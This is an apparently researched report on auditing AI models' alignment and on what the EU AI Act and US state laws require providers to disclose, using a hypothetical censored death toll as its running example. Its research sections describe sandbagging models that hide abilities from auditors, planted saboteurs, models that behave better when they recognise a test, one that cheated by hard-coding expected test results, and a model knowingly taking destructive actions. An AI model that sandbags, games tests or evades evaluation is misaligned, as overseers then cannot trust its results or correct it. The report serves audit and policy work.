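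Casper and colleagues also worried that a model could pass a statistical test for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches its answers. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for this by altering the model's activations, and often found substantial bias where the usual black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed some of these findings, so better prompts could have revealed the problem if auditors had thought of them.

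In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditing team had 160 person-hours, could prompt the models and had some access to their activations. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag. Detectors that read the activations did better than black-box methods, but the odd habits triggered them too.

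The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on one correctly worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This affects the fine-tuning test from the first section, which relies on frank answers about other historical events. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from tasks on which a model wasn't sandbagging did not bring out what it was hiding. If the same is true of knowledge of the killings, the auditor will need examples that are close to the forbidden subject but don't give away the figure.

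Behavioural tests can be enough to catch a model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was visible in individual transcripts but not in the averages.

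Anthropic or researchers working with it ran most of these experiments. They already had the access that an outside auditor would have to request, and they knew the tools well.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better in the test. Its output does not always show that it has recognized the test, which is a strong reason to give auditors access to its internals.

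Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (June 2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated, "not always verbalized". The card for Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model talks openly about testing much more than earlier models did. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only the cases it verbalizes, so an auditor has to look at its activations to find the others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into text during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning it.

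An auditor with access to internals can also alter a model's internal processing and test how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes suppressing the activations associated with evaluation awareness and repeating the behavioural tests. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the card reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. Most other results barely changed.

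This may mean that the ordinary tests made the model look safer than it would be in use. It may also mean that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, the model would wonder the same thing with real users, and suppressing the thought removes a real safeguard. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. He also notes that the suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested much more than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may understate the effect.

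The Mythos 5 card describes another use for model internals. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its activations indicates that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An auditor who saw only the outputs might have attributed the actions to a mistake.

These findings come from a company studying its own models with tools that can mislead. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the methods still underestimate evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the AI graders came from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An independent auditor with access to activations could check the company's interpretations and use different graders.

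Whether a model can detect tests matters more for some rules than for others. If a provider trains its model always to give the official death toll, the model will give it in tests too, whether or not it detects them. Detection matters more when a tendency appears only in what looks like real use, or when a provider deliberately trains its model to pass audits (discussed in a later section).

### Traits that a reader can't find in the data

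An auditor who reads a model's alignment data may still miss some of what the model learned from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession anyway, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" and naming the cat as its favourite animal.

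Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and in a small open-weight model. An auditor who read every line of such data would find only numbers. The data might look just as harmless if the teacher model were loyal to a government instead of fond of cats.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the danger may be limited to models trained in this way. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI does not give details of how its fine-tuning service works. Without a description of the training method, an auditor would have the same difficulty judging whether a provider's data could carry a hidden trait.

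Providers often train models on text that other models wrote, so the auditor also needs to know where the data came from. The instruction given to the teacher model looks suspicious even though the number sequences it generated do not. An auditor would therefore learn more from a record of which model generated each dataset, and under what instructions, than from rereading the numbers. A provider could withhold this record, which is part of outside-the-box access, and still truthfully claim to have handed over all its training data.

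### Policies, data and internals

There is good reason to expect that disclosing written policies would help auditors, but none of these experiments tested this directly by giving the rules to one group of auditors and withholding them from another. The best indirect evidence comes from AuditBench, where agents could check a suspicion fairly easily but struggled to come up with the right one. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Although an interpretability tool pointed to programming problems, the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Someone with the annotators' guidelines would start with the right suspicion.

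Knowing how people use a model helps for a similar reason. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models misbehaved mostly on work for Anthropic, and the researchers concluded that the models would be hard to tell from benign ones without examples of that work. Researchers could easily test the value of disclosing policies by giving them to only half of a set of auditing agents.

There is moderate evidence that access to training data reveals problems that outside testing misses. Searching the data was important to success in the hidden-objective game, where the researchers had planted the objective partly through documents that described it. Refusal examples about the killings would be about as easy to find. Data access is much less likely to reveal a bias spread thinly through billions of pages, or a trait that a teacher model passed on through numbers it generated.

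Access to model internals has been tested the most, and its results are the most mixed. Varied prompts have usually worked better than reading activations for finding an unknown rule, and nothing has worked well on the hardest models. Internals have been more useful when the auditor has a specific question, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or has detected that it is in a test. Much of the benefit came from far less access than a copy of the weights would give. An auditor could do a good deal with prefilling, text completion, activations from a single layer and permission to fine-tune the model on the provider's own servers.

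## What must providers disclose under the EU AI Act, and to whom?

The EU AI Act requires providers to describe how they trained their models, mostly to a regulator. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must document their training methods and data for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give a shorter account to companies that build products on the model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't require them to disclose anything directly to independent auditors, who get access only if the Commission appoints them or the provider invites them.

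The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, including companies outside the EU, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Providers have extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as models "with systemic risk" because they could do serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

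The rules take effect in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Disclosure duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and fine providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Disclosure duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
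| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI systems |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems, as the last row shows. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves unchanged the disclosure duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate these models and fine their providers. But it also lets the AI Office inspect finished AI systems, and these new inspection powers could extend to some alignment data.

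### The file kept for the AI Office

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act sets out the main disclosure duties. Each provider must draw up technical documentation of its model, including the training and testing process, and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority only "upon request".

Under Annex XI of the Act, the file must describe the provider's training methods and techniques, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and what it designed the model to optimise for. The file must also give the type and provenance of the data and explain how the provider obtained and selected them, how it curated them (for example, by cleaning and filtering), and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias.

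This covers much of what an auditor of alignment would want to know, but only as a description. The opening of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* also limits the duty to what is "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The provider in the earlier massacre example might truthfully state in its file that it filtered web pages with keyword and domain lists, and that annotators rated answers for accuracy and for compliance with local law, without mentioning the massacre. The AI Office would still learn from the file that a keyword list and annotator guidelines existed, and could ask for them by name.

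For models with systemic risk, the file must also contain a detailed account of how the provider evaluated the model. According to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must also describe, "where applicable", the measures it has put in place for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The Act's disclosure rules therefore explicitly cover alignment, at least for these models. But a description of these measures reveals much less than the refusal examples or the annotators' instructions would, and the Act doesn't specify how much detail it requires.

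Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation duties towards both the AI Office and downstream companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

The exemption makes some sense, but providers can publish weights without the annotator guidelines or refusal examples, as DeepSeek did. A provider could give away a censored model below the systemic-risk threshold and not have to describe its post-training to anyone, beyond the information about data in the public summary.

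### What customers and the public receive

The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, such as a publisher that uses a commercial model to run a history tutor. The model's provider must give the downstream provider enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. *Annex XII* of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated them, but not the training methods. The Act also protects trade secrets, so a provider can cite them as a reason to withhold information.

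A hidden rule about a massacre is plainly a limitation if the product is a history tutor, so the publisher could argue that the provider had to mention it. The Act also lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office. The publisher could get a regulator's attention more easily than an ordinary user could, but it would first have to notice that something was wrong.

The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The AI Office published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). The template divides the data into public datasets, licensed or other private datasets, pages collected from the web, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. For web pages, the provider lists the domains that supplied the most content. For synthetic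 data, it identifies the models that generated the data, which would help an auditor trace the kind of hidden trait seen in the subliminal learning experiments.

The summary covers data from all stages of training, including alignment, but only in broad categories. The refusal data in our example might appear as privately commissioned text or as synthetic data. The list of domains could help a little, because a historian might notice that a large newspaper with extensive coverage of the massacre is missing. But the provider may have left it out for copyright reasons, and smaller sites would not appear on the list anyway. The template covers how providers respect copyright and remove illegal content, but does not require them to say which lawful subjects they filtered out.

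### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to draft a more specific Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following it, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk.

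The transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), is meant to help the AI Office check the compliance of providers that rely on the Code. Its main tool is a documentation form that turns the lists in Annexes XI and XII into fields and shows who may receive each answer. The AI Office can receive most of the training details, while downstream companies get fewer.

The safety and security chapter requires much more disclosure about alignment policy. A signatory writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk and sends it to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers how the provider developed the model and assessed and reduced its risks. It also includes the provider's specification of how the model should behave: the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise instructions, the topics on which it should refuse,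 and the system prompt.

This is the closest EU rules come to the disclosure of alignment policy that Ball and Hackemann want. An honest report from the provider in our example would list the massacre among the refused topics. But the report goes to a regulator, and the public gets at most a summary, from which the provider may remove sensitive material. The report also gives only the provider's own statement of its rules, not the examples used to train the model to follow them.

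The same chapter requires independent external evaluators to test models with systemic risk. A provider is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The evaluators examine systemic risks, and the Code requires every signatory to consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. A model that gives millions of people a false death toll on a government's orders arguably poses a risk of harmful manipulation. But evaluators could reasonably think their task is to test whether a user could use the model to persuade others, and they would then not check the model's own answers for slant.

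By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore committed to giving the AI Office Grok's system prompt, which was behind the model's sudden political shifts, but not to filling in the documentation form.

The Omnibus slightly reduced the legal status the Code could gain. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission instead assesses whether codes cover the legal duties and publishes the result.

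### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to request documentation from providers since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 91*). It can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to make such a request. Before any formal request, the AI Office may hold a discussion with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

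Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself in two situations. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information the provider supplied is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

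The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies the access the Commission may request, including the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state during a conversation. The Commission may also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

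On paper, this is more than enough for the techniques that worked best in the auditing experiments, such as prefilling and fine-tuning. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluation, which would help keep the tests secret, as Apollo Research suggested.

The regulation also addresses much of the problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit. The Commission selects experts through an open call, a standing list, a procurement procedure or direct appointment from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert on stated grounds. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which may be unavoidable while so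 many people who can evaluate these models learned how by working with the companies.

The Commission and its experts must keep most of what they find confidential. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and source code, and it allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. Appointed experts have the same confidentiality duties. Once formal proceedings have begun, the European Commission's regulation allows the Commission to disclose information that a company has marked as confidential if there is an "overriding interest". The Commission must first notify the company and give it at least a week to object.

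Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest under the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

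### Could the AI Office obtain a refusal dataset?

Suppose our provider sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and keeps 3,000 training examples in which the model declines to discuss the massacre. A downstream publisher has complained, and the AI Office now wants the examples.

The AI Office could start with a sentence in the technical file such as "we trained the model to decline sensitive requests". It could then use Article 91 to ask which requests the provider considered sensitive and how it trained the model to decline them. It would also have a good argument that the training examples themselves are "necessary" information, because the provider had to describe its alignment measures and the Office can't tell whether the description is complete without seeing at least some of what it describes. The provider could answer that a sample or a list of topics is enough, and the rule that authorities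 request only what is strictly necessary would support that answer.

An evaluation under Article 92 is the other possible route, but it may not cover training data. Article 92 and its implementing regulation grant access to the model, and the regulation names the weights, code and infrastructure but not the training data. The provider could therefore argue that a model doesn't include the data used to train it. The AI Office could reply that staff who train the model can open the dataset, and that the Commission may request every level of access that employees have. The rules are too new for courts to have settled the question.

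The AI Office could therefore probably obtain the refusal dataset, or a large part of it, if it knew what it wanted and could connect the request to a duty under the Act. Its case would be weaker if it asked for all the refusal data in the hope of finding something. The auditing agents in AuditBench struggled most with working out what to suspect, and the AI Office would still face that difficulty because it must give reasons for its requests.

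The Act doesn't forbid a model from giving a government's figure for a massacre. If a provider left the rule telling the model to do so out of a file that should have described it, the AI Office could act on the omission. If the provider described the rule accurately, the AI Office would need to show that the rule created a systemic risk, for example to the right to receive information.

An independent auditor acting alone could not obtain the dataset. The Act gives outside researchers no right to request a provider's technical file or access to its model. The Commission could appoint the auditor as an expert, but the auditor would then work for the Commission and could not publish the findings independently. A provider that has signed the Code might hire the auditor as an external evaluator, but the provider would then strongly influence what the auditor sees. The Code also requires tests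 of the model rather than inspection of the training data.

AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok in the social network X, are a partial exception. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires these platforms to assess their risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, calls these assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems on such platforms. An auditor with this mandate could legitimately ask about a rule on a massacre, and the platform must give its auditors access to relevant data. But the audit covers the platform's compliance, so the auditor would have to show why the model's training examples were relevant.

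Article 53 requires providers to describe their training methods and data, but the fullest descriptions go only to authorities that ask for them. The duty does not extend to the data themselves, and it does not cover independent auditors. The common claim that the Act already makes providers disclose their training methods and data is therefore mostly wrong.

### High-risk systems and the new inspection powers

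The Act gives authorities much stronger rights over high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Article 74 requires providers to give the authorities full access to their training, validation and testing datasets. The authorities can also obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Article 74 therefore treats source code as more sensitive than training data, whereas the rules for evaluating general-purpose models mention only source code.

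Some high-risk systems also need approval from an accredited auditor, which the Act calls a notified body. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) explains that providers show a high-risk system complies either through internal checks or through an assessment by a notified body. Notified bodies can examine the training data and, under strict conditions, the trained model. The EU has therefore accepted in principle that a private auditor may read a company's training data, but it doesn't apply that principle to general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot can influence far more people than a hiring tool does, but wide use alone doesn't make it high-risk.

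The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text contains a new Article 75a, which lets AI Office staff enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, question its employees and order it to preserve documents. The AI Office can also appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it. It can fine a company that resists, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

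These powers extend only as far as the rules they enforce, and few of those rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. One is the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. From 2 December 2026, it will apply to any system that could foreseeably produce such images unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning and "refusal training" among the possible safeguards. If the AI Office investigated whether an image generator's safeguards were adequate, it could therefore demand to see how the provider trained it to refuse, and could send in auditors to check. The legal basis for demanding refusal data is fairly clear for sexual images but much less certain for history.

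### Three fallacies about data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) identifies three mistakes that lawmakers make when they require companies to disclose training data. They ask for information that can't achieve the stated goal (the specification gap), and they write duties that nobody enforces (the enforcement gap). They also assume that disclosure will change how companies behave or what the public understands, when it often does neither (the impact gap or outcome gap).

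They divide disclosure into levels to make the specification gap visible. The lower levels provide descriptions of the data, and the higher levels provide access to it. The table applies these levels to the massacre example. Its last two columns give an assessment of how the levels apply to alignment and to the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Level | What the recipient gets | What it could show about the massacre | Who gets it under the Act |
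|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | A description of the contents, sources and processing | That the provider filtered pages or trained refusals, if the description is specific | The public in outline; the AI Office in more detail |
| 1b: supply chain information | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data | Which contractor wrote the refusals | The AI Office in part; little explicit duty on contractors |
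| 2a: membership access | Yes-or-no answers on whether a given document is in the data | Whether well-known histories of the massacre are missing | Nobody automatically |
| 2b: subset access | A sample | Some of the refusals, with luck | The AI Office, if it can justify the request |
| 2c: full access | All the data | The refusals and the gaps in the web text | Perhaps the AI Office, in part |

Membership access is the most interesting level for an alignment auditor. An auditor who suspects a pre-training filter could submit fifty standard articles about the massacre and fifty about comparable events elsewhere. If the provider had used nearly all of the second group and none of the first, that would be strong evidence of a filter, and the provider wouldn't have had to show anyone its data. The auditor would still depend on the provider to answer truthfully. Shen and colleagues write that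 no current policy mandates this level of access. That is true for individuals and for general-purpose models, but the authorities' full access to datasets for high-risk systems already includes membership access.

Samples are less useful when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose the provider needed only 50 refusals about the massacre, mixed into a much larger set of alignment data, and an auditor reads a random 1% of the set. The sample has about a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of containing none of them. Even a 5% sample would miss them all about 8% of the time. An auditor who could search the entire set for the name of the place would find them in seconds.

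Like Cen and colleagues, Shen and colleagues argue that data alone don't determine how a model behaves, since a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training. They also say that no transparency requirement covers algorithm design, which seems too strong for the EU, because Annex XI requires a description of training methods and design choices. But only authorities receive that description, so the public gets a summary of the data without an account of how the developer trained on it.

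Nutrition labels in the United States, which people often cite as a model for AI transparency, illustrate the gap between requiring disclosure and enforcing it. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for labels later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Companies therefore had little reason to worry about inaccurate labels, even though the disclosure rules were detailed.

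Shen and colleagues recommend that a law make one main agency responsible, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models under the Commission and allows substantial fines. Resources are less certain, because the sentence the Omnibus added requiring "adequate resources" for the AI Office gives no figure and is subject to the normal EU budget process.

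From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had disclosure duties that the Commission couldn't enforce with fines. The Commission has now had its enforcement powers for about two months, and there is little public evidence of how it has used them. Requests for information are the natural place to start, because the Commission can conduct an evaluation to check compliance only where the information it has already gathered is insufficient. Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may not learn what it asked for or what providers left out of their answers. Fines will take longer, because the Commission must first give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

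Checking the disclosures will be harder than collecting them. Shen and colleagues distinguish between confirming that a provider used the data it disclosed and confirming that it disclosed all the data it used. Techniques can test, with varying reliability, whether a particular document was in the training data. But someone who doesn't know which documents to test for can hardly establish that nothing is missing. If a provider gives the AI Office a description of 40 categories of refusal, the Office has no simple way to find out whether there are more. Its best options are probably to search the data directly, interview the staff who built the datasets and compare their answers with the model's behaviour.

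The outcome gap may be the most serious for alignment policy. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful, and that companies can turn transparency into a public relations exercise. Few users are likely to read a training-data summary before asking a chatbot about history, and those who do won't find the rule that governs its answer. Under the current law, the disclosures most likely to change a provider's behaviour are those the public never sees, such as a list of refused topics that the provider must defend to a regulator that can request the training examples.

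## Which US laws and pledges call for independent audits?

Illinois is the only US state that requires AI companies to hire an independent auditor, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors without requiring any company to use one, and New York dropped an audit requirement from its law. At the federal level, six companies have made a nonbinding promise to use an external auditor.

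### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so alignment training can help bring a company under the law.

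Each of these companies must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It also requires a transparency report for each new model, with the model's intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments.

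The company therefore writes much of the standard that its auditor applies. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company protects unreleased weights and how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous. But the company only has to describe its approach to each, so it can pass the audit more easily if it promises little.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk limits the audit further. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A rule that makes a chatbot repeat a government's false death toll falls outside this definition, so the auditor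 would have no reason to look for it.

Illinois doesn't license or register AI auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. Nobody outside the company being audited has to confirm this before the audit starts. An accountancy firm that had hired a few AI safety researchers could probably qualify.

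The company chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same firm, so the auditor still has an incentive to please a repeat client, which worried Brundage and colleagues.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company can make the auditor read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to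 tell whether that included any training data.

The company receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow.

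The state can request the audit report, but the company may redact it. Another provision exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have an unredacted report, but they gave officials no explicit right to demand one.

A company that doesn't get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be at least 3%. The largest developers earn many times more, so the fine alone is unlikely to worry them.

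### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

California's main law on frontier AI is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Much as in Illinois, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also issue transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says these reports must describe the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A company could comply by reporting that it used no third-party evaluators.

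A separate law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. This duty began on 1 January 2026, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The documentation is the developer's own description of its data, like the EU's public summary, and no auditor has to check it.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern auditors. The sponsor of SB 813 calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But under the enacted text, no developer has to hire an auditor to operate in California (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

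SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply and what they need to show. It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency also sets procedures for suspending or removing an organization, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

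This is the closest any of these states comes to accreditation based on competence. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine how demanding it is. Working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on those criteria.

An approved organization reports each year to the agency and the legislature about its own methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to tell them what it found at any company. The Act also gives it no right to enter a company or see anything there, so access would depend on a contract.

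Companies do have one reason to hire an approved auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This benefit is much smaller than the liability protection in the scheme that Scholl criticised, so companies have less incentive to look for a lenient auditor.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill included a state commission on AI standards, audits against an "advanced safety standard" and audits of legal compliance, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission, and it defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, a covered audit under that law would be too.

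AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to supply contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and their standard operating procedure. Auditors don't have to pass a test, and the state must display a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement.

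Registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign a team with the necessary skills, and refuse to audit their own work. People who held a relevant job at a company in the previous 12 months can't audit it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

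If someone complains, the agency may investigate and can remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their profession's existing rules instead. Their accountancy licence is the only licence in the scheme.

The report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. But the report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. An auditor who asked for the refusal data and didn't get them would have to record the gap if it mattered to the audit, so the company could not later show the report to a customer or a court as if the auditor had seen everything.

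The register covers only auditors who assess a system on someone else's behalf, and only when the audit concerns compliance with state law, so it shouldn't affect historians or journalists who test chatbots on their own initiative.

### New York removed its audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some descriptions still mention an annual audit because earlier versions of the act had one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to hire an independent third party every year to audit the company's safety protocols, and to publish a redacted summary.

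MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced included the auditor requirement but that lawmakers later removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The two accounts are hard to reconcile on when the requirement was removed, but the timing no longer matters because the final version repealed and replaced the earlier text. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that RAISE, like SB 53, does not require the audits that Illinois does.

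RAISE doesn't require an audit, so it doesn't define an accredited auditor. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports match California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise the law and can make rules under it, but it's unclear whether those rules could restore the audit requirement.

### The White House Accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

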